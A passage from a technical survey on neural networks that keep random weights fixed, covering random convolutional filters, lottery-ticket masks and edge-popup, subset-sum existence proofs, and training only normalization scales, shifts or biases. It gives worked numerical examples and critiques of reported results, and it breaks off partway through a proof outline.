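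The Mackey-Glass network also doesn't fully fit this view. During the prediction, Jaeger and Haas fed its output back into the reservoir through random weights w_fb. If the output is a plain weighted sum, w_out·x, the network behaves exactly like one with the recurrent matrix W + w_fb w_outᵀ, so the regression changes the effective recurrent weights, though only by the product of one column and one row. The match is only approximate in this experiment because the output unit applied a tanh. Still, the recurrence was partly trained while the network ran on its own, which it did for over a thousand steps before visibly drifting from the true signal.

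### Random convolutional filters

In computer vision, convolutional networks with random filters worked surprisingly well. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in an image, and a pooling layer combines the results from neighboring positions. In 2009, Jarrett and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the output of one such pair of layers with random filters. The classifier recognized 53% of the objects in Caltech101, a set of photographs in about a hundred categories. Training the filters as well raised its accuracy only to 54.2%, as Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011) recount in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*.

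Saxe and colleagues worked out why random filters do so well in this arrangement. They studied pooling units that square the filter's outputs at neighboring positions and add them up. Convolution multiplies the strength of each spatial frequency in the image by its strength in the filter, so the pooled sum is proportional to

Σ |F(v)|² |X(v)|²,

where F and X are the Fourier transforms of the filter and of the patch of image that the unit receives, and v runs over the frequencies. For a patch with a fixed total energy, this sum is largest when all the energy is at the filter's strongest frequency. Even a filter of pure noise has a strongest frequency, so the unit usually responds most to a regular pattern of stripes. Shifting the stripes sideways changes only their phase, which does not appear in the sum. The unit is therefore selective for one kind of pattern and tolerant of its position,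 as good visual features often are. The result is exact if the filter wraps around the edges of the patch, and nearly exact for large patches if it does not.

When Saxe and colleagues used a different random filter at every location instead of sharing one across positions, accuracy fell by an average of 3.8 percentage points on grayscale images of toys from the NORB data set and by 1.5 points on a grayscale version of CIFAR-10. These networks still did significantly better than a classifier working directly on the pixels. The shape of the distribution the random weights were drawn from made no difference as long as it was centered on zero.

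Training the filters improved every design tested. The best trained network reached 59.5% accuracy on grayscale CIFAR-10 images, compared with 53.2% for the best random one. But many trained networks did worse than random networks with better filter and pooling sizes. Designs that worked well with random weights also tended to work well once trained, so researchers could test a design about 30 times faster by skipping the training. On the standard NORB task, random filters reached 95.2%, compared with 94.4% for an earlier trained convolutional network and 97.2% for the best method listed.

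Saxe and colleagues concluded that much of the performance people had credited to learning came from the architecture. This partly supports the random-features view, since the filters were useful without being learned. It also means that the useful part was the convolution and pooling that people had designed, and that the random numbers only set the filter weights within that design.

Random filters looked almost as good as trained ones in 2011 partly because people could not yet train deep networks well. The networks tested had one convolutional layer and one pooling layer, and the researchers stopped the final stage of training after 80 iterations to save time. Frankle and colleagues' fully trained 110-layer network later did far better on CIFAR-10 in color.

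### Frozen encoders in reinforcement learning

Random convolutional filters are being used again as encoders for agents that learn from images by trial and error. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues that found frozen random features surprisingly competitive as a baseline. Norton compares frozen and trained encoders in several Atari games. The agents with frozen encoders train more than a readout, since two trained hidden layers follow the encoder and 72.5% of all parameters are trained.

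In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, three agents with frozen encoders, trained in the same way, averaged 14.1, 18.4 and 18.7. The best agent with a trained encoder averaged 20.6, but only 2 of 14 attempts to train one reached expert play.

Breakout was much harder for the frozen agents. Norton used a version in which the game repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, so that an agent can't succeed by memorizing a fixed sequence of moves. Three frozen runs scored 49, 53 and 63, while an agent with a trained encoder scored 298. Other frozen agents, trained without the random repeats, had scored between 221 and 351, but their scores dropped by 41% to 93% when Norton added the repeats. These agents apparently relied on the game being predictable. The size of the gap between frozen and trained encoders is uncertain because there were few runs and the three low scores all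 came from one random encoder.

In the three Pong agents with frozen random encoders, only 5, 7 and 11 of the 64 units in the first trained layer were active, while agents with trained encoders kept nearly all of them active. Norton suggests that the count reflects how many independent quantities the game requires an agent to track, and that the random encoder limits how many of them the agent can reach. But subtracting the average screen, which doesn't change what an agent must track, kept nearly all the units active in Norton's other Pong experiment. The low counts were therefore probably due more to the bright background than to the number of quantities the game requires.

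### Fitting the distribution of the random weights

Two methods from 2026 keep the weights random but change the distribution they come from. The usual practice is to draw every weight independently, with the same variance for each input. In an image of a handwritten digit, a corner pixel that is almost always blank then gets weights of the same typical size as a pixel in the middle.

*HalfNet* learns a better distribution during training. In Alpaydın (2026), *HalfNet*, the weights of each hidden unit h are

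r_h = B z_h + σ ∘ ε_h,

where z_h is a short list of k random numbers, ε_h is a list with one random number per input, and ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The random numbers stay fixed. Training adjusts the matrix B and the list σ, which all units in the layer share, along with a scale and a shift for each unit and the readout. If one imagined drawing z_h and ε_h afresh many times, the weights would follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance BBᵀ + diag(σ²).

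On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a network with 64 hidden units became substantially more accurate once it could learn σ, which in effect sets how much each pixel matters. Adding B improved accuracy further. With k = 16, Alpaydın reached 95.30%, compared with 97.14% when all weights were trained. On CIFAR-10, a version with k = 32 in its largest layer matched the fully trained network with about an eighth as many parameters, although ordinary training also shaped the convolutional filters in front of it.

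The formula can also be read in a way that is less favorable to random features. A hidden unit computes r_h·x = z_h·(Bᵀx) + ε_h·(σ ∘ x), which is a trained linear map of the input followed by fixed random weights. In the MNIST network with k = 16, the hidden layer has 13,456 trained parameters and the readout has 650, so most of the trained parameters act before the random weights. B and σ may also have adapted to the particular random numbers used in training, rather than describing a distribution from which any draw would work. Drawing new values of z_h and ε_h after training would test this.

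*CAWI* (Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad, 2026) stays much closer to the original method. It measures how the input features vary together, without using the correct answers, and draws weights with a similar pattern of dependence. If two features tend to be high at the same time, a hidden unit's weights for them also tend to be high together. To do this, it replaces each feature's values with their ranks, fits a copula (a function that describes the dependence between variables separately from their individual distributions), and samples the weights from it. The weights then stay frozen, and ridge regression finds the readout.

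Across 83 small classification data sets, average accuracy rose from 78.08% with independent weights to 79.35% with weights drawn using a copula. But Akhtar and colleagues tried five types of copula on each data set and counted only the one with the highest test accuracy. The best of five ordinary random draws would also tend to beat a single draw, so the 1.27-point gain overstates the benefit.

Their results for individual copulas are more informative. In 16 tasks that involved telling two types of breast tumor apart, a network with one random layer did better with the t copula than with independent weights 15 times, with an average gain of 2.0 points across all 16. A deeper random network did better with the same copula 6 times and worse 9 times. Matching the dependence in the inputs seems to help when the random weights act directly on those inputs, but it does not help in general.

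*CAWI* and *HalfNet* both treat plain random draws as wasteful, at least in small networks. *CAWI* remains largely consistent with the random-features view, because the readout is still the only part that learns from the correct answers. *HalfNet* departs from it much more, since the task determines which directions in the input the random units respond to. Using more plain random units could be an alternative to both methods, since each unit takes little computation. Neither set of experiments tests this properly, because the hidden layer in *HalfNet* had 64 units on MNIST and 256 on CIFAR-10, and the single-layer networks in *CAWI* had at most 203.

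## Selecting a working network from random weights with a mask

A mask either keeps each random weight unchanged or sets it to zero. This applies even to the readout weights, which random-feature methods train. Some image classifiers made this way perform nearly as well as ordinary trained ones, and researchers have proved that a large enough random network contains a good approximation of any smaller network. These results suggest that training could consist only of selecting weights.

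### Masks taken from trained networks

In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018), Frankle and Carbin trained networks, deleted the smallest weights, returned the others to their initial values and trained again. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), Zhou, Lan and colleagues skipped the second round of training. They trained a network on MNIST digits, made a mask that kept the weights with the largest final values, and applied it to the original random weights. The mask raised the random network's accuracy from about 10%, which is chance, to nearly 40%.

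Accuracy rose to about 80% when the mask favored weights that had also kept their sign during training. Zhou and colleagues then kept only the sign of each surviving weight and gave these weights the same magnitude within each layer, which raised accuracy to 86%. They named masks that work on untrained weights "supermasks."

Signs also mattered when the surviving weights were trained. Networks learned poorly if those weights first received new random values, but well if the new values kept the old signs. Zhou and colleagues suggest that gradient descent has trouble moving a weight across zero.

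Zhou and colleagues explain supermasks by proposing that masking partly trains the network. Many of the weights that ended up small had been moving toward zero, so setting them to zero moves them further in the same direction. To test this, they set a deleted weight to zero only if it had moved toward zero, and otherwise froze it at its initial value. After retraining, these networks did as well as networks produced by the usual method when few weights were deleted, and better when many were.

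### Learning the mask directly

Zhou and colleagues also trained masks from scratch while the weights stayed frozen. They gave each weight an adjustable number, which a sigmoid function converted into a probability between 0 and 1. At every step, they included each weight with that probability and adjusted its number by gradient descent. To make up for the missing weights, they multiplied the remaining ones in each layer by the ratio of all weights to remaining weights.

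The table shows the accuracy of four networks on new images, at the best pruning level for each kind of mask. The masks in both columns act on the original random weights.

| Network | Mask taken from a trained network | Learned mask | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 79.3% | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| 2 convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 22.3% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| 4 convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 23.7% | 71.7% | 75.4% |
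| 6 convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 24.0% | 76.3% | 78.3% |

Learned masks matched ordinary training on MNIST and came within 2 to 4 points of it on CIFAR-10. Replacing the random weights with constants of the same sign changed these results by at most one point, so the weights' exact sizes hardly mattered here either.

### The edge-popup algorithm

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues suspected that sampling held this method back, because the algorithm almost never sees the same subnetwork twice. Their alternative, edge-popup, which they introduced in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019), gives each weight a score and involves no sampling. It repeats these steps for each batch of training examples:

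1. In every layer, keep the weights whose scores are in the top k percent and set the others to zero.
2. Run the network and calculate the loss L.
3. Update the scores of all the weights, including those that are currently switched off.

For a weight w that connects unit u to unit v, the update is

s ← s − α · (∂L/∂I) · w · Z,

where s is the score, α is the step size, Z is the activation of u and I is the sum that enters v. The product w · Z is what the connection adds to the sum, or would add if it were switched on. The derivative ∂L/∂I gives the effect of a small increase in the sum on the loss. A connection's score therefore rises if its contribution would lower the loss.

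The gradient of the loss with respect to a score is almost always zero, because a tiny change in a score leaves the ranking unchanged. Edge-popup therefore uses a straight-through estimator, which calculates the gradient as if the mask value were equal to the score. This also allows a weight that is switched off to be switched back on.

In the earlier three-unit network, the input (2, 1) gives units A, B and C activations of 0, 0.2 and 2.6. Their output weights are 0.7, −0.4 and 0.3. Suppose the mask may keep two of these weights, and each of the three starts with the score below.

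| Connection | Weight × activation | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | −0.08 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.47 |

At first A and B are on, so the output is −0.08. The correct output is 1, and with half the squared error as the loss, the derivative is −0.08 − 1 = −1.08. A step size of 0.2 changes each score by 0.216 times the figure in the second column. C's score is now higher than B's, so C replaces B and the output becomes 0.78, with no weight changed. Ramanujan and colleagues proved that such a swap lowers the loss on the current batch if the loss is smooth and the swap changes the sum only slightly.

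### How well masked random networks perform

On CIFAR-10, edge-popup worked best when it kept between 30% and 70% of the weights. Near 0%, the network has too few weights to perform well, and near 100%, it is almost the same as the original random network. The number of possible masks is largest when half the weights are kept.

Wider networks gave better results. A wide enough network with six convolutional layers performed as well with half its random weights masked out as it did after full training. Accuracy also improved when Ramanujan and colleagues widened a network but kept the same number of weights after masking, which suggests that having more random weights to choose from helps, even when no more of them are used.

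They then moved to ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. ResNets are a family of deep image classifiers, and the number in each name indicates the network's depth.

| Network | Weights in use | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, trained | 21.8 million | 73.3% |
| Wide ResNet-50, masked, Gaussian weights | 20.6 million | 67.95% |
| Wide ResNet-50, masked, constant weights with random signs | 20.6 million | 73.3% |
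| Wide ResNet-50, trained | 69 million | 78.1% |

The best masked network matched the accuracy of a trained ResNet-34 while using slightly fewer weights. This is the most impressive result for selection, because the first and last layers were also random and the scale and shift parameters stayed at their default values. But edge-popup selected from 69 million random weights, and the full network was 4.8 points more accurate when trained normally. Ramanujan and colleagues expected larger random networks to do better.

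The distribution of the random weights strongly affected accuracy. Constants with random signs beat Gaussian weights by more than 5 points in the Wide ResNet-50 and by about 7 in an ordinary ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, accuracy dropped sharply when the weights followed Glorot and Bengio's older rule, which makes them smaller by a factor of √2. On ImageNet, enlarging the weights by a factor of √(1/k), where k is the fraction of weights the mask keeps, also helped by compensating for those it removes.

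*Slot Machines* (2021) selects each connection's weight from several fixed random values, rather than from one random value and zero. A small network reached 97.0% accuracy on MNIST with two values per connection and 98.2% with eight. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer convolutional network with eight values per connection did better than the same network after ordinary training.

Masked networks are also compact to store, since a computer can regenerate the random weights from a short seed. *LotteryCodec* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this to compress images. It fits a mask to a single image, and the receiver applies the mask to an identical random network to reconstruct the image. For a given file size, the images were more accurate than those from VTM, a leading conventional codec. The reconstruction also depends on learned values that describe the image and on a small trained network that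 guides the random one, both stored in the file.

Subtracting the initial weights from the final ones would erase the inner layers of Zhong and Andreas's transformers, and it would do even more damage here. Every weight in use would become zero because it still has its initial value, and only the deleted weights would remain, with their signs reversed.

### Building one weight from random numbers

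Ramanujan and colleagues argued informally that a wide enough random network should contain a good subnetwork. Any one subnetwork is very unlikely to be good, but the number of subnetworks grows so quickly with width that the chance that none is good becomes negligible. This argument doesn't establish how wide the network has to be. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) gave the first proof with a definite bound, by imitating a target network one weight at a time.

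Suppose a connection in the target network multiplies an input x by 0.37. In the random network, a layer of hidden units replaces this connection. Each hidden unit multiplies x by a random weight and applies ReLU, and the next layer multiplies the result by another random weight. If x and the first weight are both positive, the unit contributes x times the product of its two weights. Here are six such units.

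| Unit | First weight | Second weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.4 | −0.8 | −0.32 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.35 |
| E | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| F | 0.2 | −0.7 | −0.14 |

The closest single product is E's, which is off by 0.11. But the next layer adds up its inputs, so a mask can keep several units. Keeping A, C and D gives 0.63 + 0.10 − 0.35 = 0.38, which is off by only 0.01. If x is 2, the three units output 1.8, 1.0 and 1.4, and the next layer receives 0.7 × 1.8 + 0.2 × 1.0 − 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.76, compared with 0.74 from the target network.

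All six units output zero when x is negative, so the mask also needs a group of units with negative first weights, whose products again add up to about 0.37. The method relies on the identity wx = ReLU(wx) − ReLU(−wx). The random network in these proofs has twice as many layers as the target because of the extra hidden layer.

The subset-sum problem is to find numbers in a list that add up to a target. Six numbers have 64 subsets, and each additional number doubles the count. The sums stay within a similar range, so the gaps between them roughly halve each time. George Lueker proved in 1998 that the number of random values needed to come within ε of a target is proportional to only log(1/ε), whereas drawing single values until one is close enough takes about 1/ε draws. For example, a number drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 lands within 0.01 of 0.37 about once in a hundred draws.

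### From one weight to a whole network

Malach and colleagues looked for individual hidden units that were close enough on their own, instead of using sums in this way. They therefore needed a random network whose width was polynomial in the target's width and depth and in 1/ε. Two groups independently reduced this to a logarithm a few months later.

*Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (Pensia, Nagle and colleagues, 2020) applies Lueker's theorem. The target can be any ReLU network with l layers of up to d units, as long as no weight matrix increases the Euclidean norm of a vector it multiplies. With high probability, a random network with 2l layers and a width proportional to d·log(dl/ε) contains a subnetwork whose output is within ε of the target's for every input with Euclidean norm at most 1. The same random network works for all such targets, each with its own mask.

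The width doesn't need to be larger because each hidden unit can help produce more than one target weight. Each unit in the next layer can use a different subset of the same hidden units, so the same pool of random values can produce 0.37 for one connection and −0.81 for another.

Pensia and colleagues also proved that this result is close to the best possible for two-layer networks. A network with N weights has at most 2ᴺ masks, and each mask gives one fixed function. There must be enough masks to come within ε of every possible target, so the width must be at least proportional to d·log(1/ε).

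Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata (2020), in *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need*, reached a logarithmic bound by drawing the random weights from a distribution with many values near zero. This lets them approximate a target weight by adding random values together. They sort the values into size bands, work from the largest band to the smallest, and add a value whenever enough of the target remains. With one value in each of eight bands, 0.37 might be approximated as 0.25 + 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.35. The error after eight bands is at most 0.04, and each further band cuts this limit by a third.

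For a target network with ten layers of 100 units and an accuracy of 0.01, they calculate that Malach and colleagues' bound requires up to 2 × 10¹⁵ random units for each target weight, while their own requires 630. At 630 units per weight, imitating one layer of 100 units still takes more than six million hidden units. Pensia and colleagues' bound grows with the width of the target rather than its square.

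Pensia and colleagues tested the subset-sum method on a network with 397,000 weights that they had trained to recognize MNIST digits. They approximated each weight using a set of about 21 random numbers. The resulting network contained about 3.7 million random values and had the same accuracy as the original, 97.19%. Solving all the subset-sum problems took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores.

### Removing weights and removing units

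A mask that can remove only whole units is much weaker than one that can remove individual weights. Malach and colleagues proved that in a network with one hidden layer, removing units is about as powerful as training a readout on random features. Anything one method can approximate, the other can too, if its random network is polynomially larger. The mask doesn't change the units it keeps, so the network has the same limits as random features.

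Removing individual weights changes what a hidden unit responds to. Unit C in the three-unit network has weights 1.1 and 0.4 and responds to both inputs. If a mask deletes the second weight, the unit responds only to the first input. A mask learned for a task can therefore make hidden units depend on what matters for that task, even though no weight takes a new nonzero value. In this respect, selecting weights is closer to learning features than to training a readout, so its success is not evidence that random features are good enough as they are.

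### Strong lottery tickets in attention

The 2020 proofs cover fully connected ReLU networks but not transformers. A transformer's central component is attention, which lets each position in a text draw information from other positions. An attention head multiplies the internal state x at one position by a matrix W_Q to produce a query, and the state y at another position by a matrix W_K to produce a key. The dot product of the query and the key determines how much the first position draws from the second.

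A mask cannot turn a single random matrix into an arbitrary one, because each entry can only keep its random value or become zero. Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, avoided this problem by treating the query and key matrices as one. They could do this because the two matrices affect the dot product, xᵀW_QW_Kᵀy, only through their product W_QW_Kᵀ. Each entry of that product is a sum of many products of two random weights, as the subset-sum argument requires. The matrices that carry information from one position to another form a similar pair. Attention therefore already has the two layers that the proof needs, without adding any to the random version.

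With a suitable mask, a random attention mechanism can approximate any other that has the same number of heads H and input dimension d, if its queries, keys and values have a large enough dimension. For a fixed accuracy, a dimension proportional to d·log(H·d^1.5) is enough. The error does not grow with the length of the text. In experiments, it fell exponentially as the dimension of the queries, keys and values increased.

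Otsuka and colleagues extended the theorem to whole transformers, but only to those without normalization layers, which nearly all language models have. The theorem also requires more than d dimensions in every head, whereas standard transformers divide d among their heads, so each has far fewer.

### Newer ways to find masks

Edge-popup's user must choose k, ideally for each layer separately, and the theorems don't show how. *Double-Scoring* (Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues, 2026) reports that edge-popup's accuracy ranged from 18.6% to 84.4% across many settings on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The paper's method gives each layer a second set of dummy scores that belong to no weight. It ranks all the scores together, so the number of real weights it keeps depends on how many outrank the dummy scores. This number can differ between layers, although the user sets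 only one overall proportion.

With a target of removing 90% of the weights, double-scoring reached 82.7% accuracy and edge-popup 77.7%. But double-scoring removed only 81.3% of the weights, so it kept almost twice as many. In separate runs, when its masks were trimmed to remove exactly 90%, its accuracy fell to 70.2%, compared with 73.9% for edge-popup. On CIFAR-10, the two methods were about equal when they kept the same number of weights, at 46.7% and 46.2%. There is little evidence that double-scoring finds better masks of a given size, and its main benefit is that users don't have to search for good settings.

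With roughly half the weights removed, both methods reached 84% accuracy on FashionMNIST, a small task, nearly matching the 84.5% from ordinary training of the full network.

Tsayag and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates*, avoid the straight-through estimator. They multiply each frozen weight by a gate,

z = max(0, min(1, μ + ε)),

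where μ is a learned number and ε is fresh Gaussian noise at every step. Since z varies continuously between 0 and 1, gradient descent can work on it directly. The loss includes a penalty on the expected number of gates above zero, which pushes the network to do without weights it does not need. After training, they turn off the noise, keep every weight whose μ is positive and delete the rest.

On CIFAR-10, a masked Wide ResNet-50 reached 88% accuracy with 90.5% of its weights removed, and a ResNet-50 reached 83.1% with 91.5% removed. Among image transformers, also with frozen random weights, ViT-base reached 76% with 90% of its weights removed, and Swin-T reached 80% with half removed, compared with 87.3% for a trained Swin-T.

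Tsayag and Lindenbaum report that edge-popup has to keep half the weights of a Wide ResNet-50 to reach 88% accuracy. They credit that figure to Ramanujan and colleagues, whose CIFAR-10 experiments used simpler networks, so the comparison is doubtful. The transformer results are more informative and suggest that selection works in attention-based networks of ordinary shape, without the very wide heads that the theorem requires, although accuracy falls by several points.

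### Does ordinary training select weights?

A proof that a good mask exists does little to explain how to find one, or what gradient descent does in an ordinary network. The subset-sum construction starts from the weights of the target network. When Pensia and colleagues rebuilt their MNIST classifier from random numbers, they had already trained the classifier in the ordinary way, and the mask only copied the result.

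Malach and colleagues showed that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can find the best mask for every data set. They derived this from the fact that finding the best weights for a small network is just as hard in the worst case, so selecting weights is at no particular disadvantage to training them. Gradient descent still often succeeds with both weights and masks.

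Selecting weights with a mask doesn't save much computation over learning them. Edge-popup uses gradient descent to adjust one score for every weight, on the same labeled examples that ordinary training would use. Orseau and colleagues remarked that "pruning is as hard as learning" for networks with binary weights.

The theorems do not explain edge-popup's success very well either. They assume extra layers and much more width, while edge-popup finds good masks in standard designs. Pensia and colleagues also built the structure from their proof into several networks and ran edge-popup on them. Accuracy depended on how they arranged the random weights, even when the total number was about the same, so the number of weights alone does not predict how well a search will work.

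Orseau and colleagues raise the possibility that ordinary gradient descent works largely by pruning, since it could drive unneeded weights toward zero and leave a good subnetwork that was there from the start. Experiments by Zhou and colleagues count against this. If ordinary training mainly selected weights, a mask that kept the weights that ended up large should preserve most of what the network had learned. For a network with six convolutional layers, such a mask gave 24% accuracy when applied to the original random weights, compared with 78% from ordinary training. Final size is a crude basis for choosing weights, and a better rule might recover more of the accuracy. But a mask that gave 76% existed for the same kind of network, and Zhou and colleagues found it only by training the mask itself. Ordinary training reached a similar accuracy mostly by changing the values of the weights.

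## Training only normalization and bias parameters

A mask keeps or removes each weight separately, while normalization and bias parameters each act on a whole unit, so there are far fewer of them. Training only these parameters, with every weight frozen at its random value, produces working image classifiers. Researchers have also proved that a large enough network trained this way could in principle compute almost any function. Because these parameters can turn units off, training them may just be another way of masking the network.

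### Scale and shift in batch normalization

Most convolutional image classifiers use batch normalization (BatchNorm), usually between a unit's weighted sum and its activation function. During training, the network processes examples in batches. For each unit, BatchNorm calculates the mean μ and variance σ² of the unit's sums over the batch, and replaces each sum x with

γ · (x − μ)/√σ² + β.

The fraction has a mean of zero and a variance of one, which makes deep networks easier to train. Each unit has its own adjustable scale γ and shift β. In a convolutional network, a unit is a channel, meaning one filter applied at every position, so all positions share the same γ and β. After training, μ and σ² are constants, so the step amounts to multiplying the unit's weights by one number and adding another to its output.

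Neither the scale nor the shift can change the ratio between a unit's weights. Unit C in the earlier three-unit network has weights 1.1 and 0.4. A scale of 2 would make them 2.2 and 0.8. Masking the second weight would make the unit respond only to the first input, which no scale can do. The shift moves the boundary at which the unit turns on, and a very negative shift keeps it off for every input. A scale of zero makes the unit's output the same for every input.

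### Accuracy with only scales and shifts trained

Frankle and colleagues trained only 8,300 of the 1.7 million parameters in ResNet-110, and the network reached 69.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.3% after full training. They repeated the experiment with networks of other sizes, leaving even the output layer random. Larger networks, which have more random channels to scale and shift, did better.

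| Network | Trained scales and shifts | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-14 | 1,100 | 48% |
| ResNet-110 | 8,300 | 69.5% |
| ResNet-434 | 32,500 | about 80% |
| ResNet-866 | 64,700 | 82% |
| 14 layers, 32 times as wide | 35,800 | 73% |

Depth helped more than width. ResNet-434 scored about 7 points higher than the very wide 14-layer network, with slightly fewer trained parameters. Each doubling of the number of scales and shifts added a similar number of points, and this gain was 18% larger when the extra parameters came from depth rather than width.

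The distribution of the random weights made no noticeable difference, although it had mattered a great deal for masks. The starting values of the shifts did matter. When they began at 1 instead of 0, so that more units were active at the start, ResNet-866 reached 84%.

ImageNet was much harder. ResNet-200's five best guesses included the right class for 32% of the images (its top-5 accuracy), compared with 0.5% for random guessing. A random output layer might be poor at telling 1,000 classes apart, so Frankle and colleagues also trained that layer, and the best network then reached 57%. When they trained only the output layer of ResNet-200, it reached 2.7%.

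The contrast was similar on CIFAR-10 with VGG networks, which lack skip connections that carry a layer's input past the layer. Training only the output layer gave 41% accuracy in an 11-layer network and 27% in a 19-layer one. Training the scales and shifts instead gave 57% and 61%. This counts against the idea that random features need only a trained output layer, at least when the features come from many random layers. Adjusting the signal within every layer let the networks benefit from the added depth.

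### Controls

To test whether any 8,300 parameters would do as well, Frankle and colleagues trained two randomly chosen weights in each channel instead of its scale and shift. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 17 to 21 points lower, and their summary gives a figure of 56% without naming the network. Top-5 accuracy on ImageNet never exceeded 4%. To match the CIFAR-10 accuracy from training scales and shifts, they had to train 8 random weights per channel in the shallower networks and 16 in the deeper ones. Scaling and shifting a whole random feature evidently improves accuracy more than changing a few of the weights that compute it.

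Learned features were still better than random ones. Frankle and colleagues also trained every parameter in small ResNets that had about as many parameters as the large networks had scales and shifts. The small networks did better, by 5 to 10 points at best, and they take less computation to run.

Freezing the weights saves little computation during training, because backpropagation still has to pass gradients through every layer. It mainly saves storage, as with masked networks.

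### Channels that training turns off

Between a quarter and a third of the scales in the ResNets, and nearly half in the VGG networks, ended up within 0.01 of zero. For ResNet-110, the figure was 27%, compared with 4% when all parameters were trained. Nothing in the training specifically encouraged such small scales, apart from the usual mild penalty on large parameters. When Frankle and colleagues set these scales to exactly zero, accuracy did not change.

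Training therefore masks out many channels, but the remaining scales take different values. Their spread in ResNet-110 was more than twice as wide as under full training. A quarter of all scales became negative, although all had started between 0 and 1. A negative scale reverses what a unit responds to, which a mask cannot do.

### Copying a smaller network by rescaling random units

Giannou, Rajput and Papailiopoulos (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers* that the right scales and shifts can make a random ReLU network reproduce a smaller target network exactly. Their proof uses the shifts to keep units on rather than to turn any off.

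Two units from the three-unit network are enough to show how this works. Unit A has input weights 0.5 and −1.2 and an output weight of 0.7. Unit C has input weights 1.1 and 0.4 and an output weight of 0.3. Suppose the target is x − y, for inputs (x, y) of length at most 1.

If both units are always on, ReLU has no effect and the network is linear. With scales a and c, unit A contributes 0.7 × 0.5 × a = 0.35a to the coefficient of x, and unit C contributes 0.3 × 1.1 × c = 0.33c. The coefficient of y works the same way, so the scales have to satisfy

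0.35a + 0.33c = 1 and −0.84a + 0.12c = −1.

The solution is a ≈ 1.41 and c ≈ 1.54. With these scales, neither unit's sum falls below −2, so a shift of 2 keeps both units on. The shifts add 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 2 = 2 to the output, and a shift of −2 at the output removes this extra 2. The network now computes x − y without any change to its random weights.

To reproduce a layer with d inputs and d outputs, a random network must match d² weights. This gives d² equations, so the random network needs d² hidden units, each with its own scale. Giannou and colleagues proved that the equations have a solution with probability one. If the target has l layers of width d, and none of its weight matrices lengthens a vector, a random network with 2l layers, whose widths alternate between d² and d, can match it exactly on all inputs of length at most 1. Copying a network with 100 units per layer therefore takes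 hidden layers of 10,000 random units.

The random network has about as many trained parameters as the target, roughly d² per layer, but many more weights in total, proportional to d³ per layer. If the target's weight matrices have a low rank r, meaning that each is a product of two thinner matrices, a width of dr is enough.

Depth can also replace width. With skip connections that feed in the input a few coordinates at a time, the random layers can be as narrow as the target's, but each target layer requires about d random layers. This fits the finding that depth helps, although the total number of random weights is no smaller. The proof for this deeper version requires every scale to be nonzero, so it cannot rely on masking.

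### Convolutional networks

This theorem does not cover convolutional networks, which Frankle and colleagues trained. *Batch Normalization Is Sufficient for Universal Function Approximation in CNNs* (Burkholz, 2024) extended it to convolutional networks and to most common activation functions. Suppose a target layer has c₀ input channels, c₂ output channels and filters with k positions. Two random layers with c₀c₂k channels between them can reproduce it. Burkholz reduced this number to c₀c₂k − c₂ + 1 for all but a few unusual targets by also using the scales on the output channels.

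Burkholz tested the construction by training an 18-layer network normally and then solving for the scales and shifts that would make a random network copy it. The trained network had 64 channels per layer and 3 × 3 filters, so each copied layer needed 64 × 64 × 9 − 64 + 1 = 36,801 random channels, or about 23.6 million random weights to reproduce 36,864 trained ones. The original was 94.12% accurate on CIFAR-10, and the copies averaged 94.1%. The copies were also accurate when half of the random weights were zero.

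Gradient descent did not find solutions this good. Burkholz trained scales and shifts from scratch in a random network wide enough to contain a copy of a classifier with at least 94% accuracy, but the trained network reached only 90.35%, even with extra channels and a longer warm-up. Frankle and colleagues got only 61% from a much narrower VGG network. Their low accuracy was probably due more to a lack of random channels than to the limits of gradient descent, although the architectures also differed in other ways.

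The theory also suggests why turning channels off might help. Frankle and colleagues used networks whose neighboring layers had similar widths, so there were far too few channels to control every output of the next layer. An output the network cannot control is a random mixture that interferes with later layers. Removing some outputs leaves enough channels to control the others.

Copying a network exactly takes about as many trained parameters as the network has weights. Approximating a function can take far fewer if someone designs the fixed part instead of drawing it at random. Zhang (2026), in *Sharp Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with Affine Latent Parameterizations*, studied networks in which a fixed affine map turns M adjustable numbers into all P weights and biases. For a broad class of continuous functions, the best achievable worst-case error depends on the product of P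 and M, as long as M is no larger than P. A larger network can therefore make up for fewer adjustable numbers. But the proof packs long strings of binary digits into single numbers, which requires unlimited precision, so this is not a practical way to train a network.

### Training only the biases

A bias shifts a neuron's input without scaling it. In neuroscience, it can represent a steady input from another part of the brain, which might change what a circuit does without changing its connections. Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, proved that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs when only its biases are trained. All its weights, including the readout weights, stay random. For any desired accuracy and any probability below 1, a wide enough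 finite network can reach that accuracy with at least that probability.

The proof has three steps:

1. By a classical theorem, some ordinary network with n hidden units approximates the function well.
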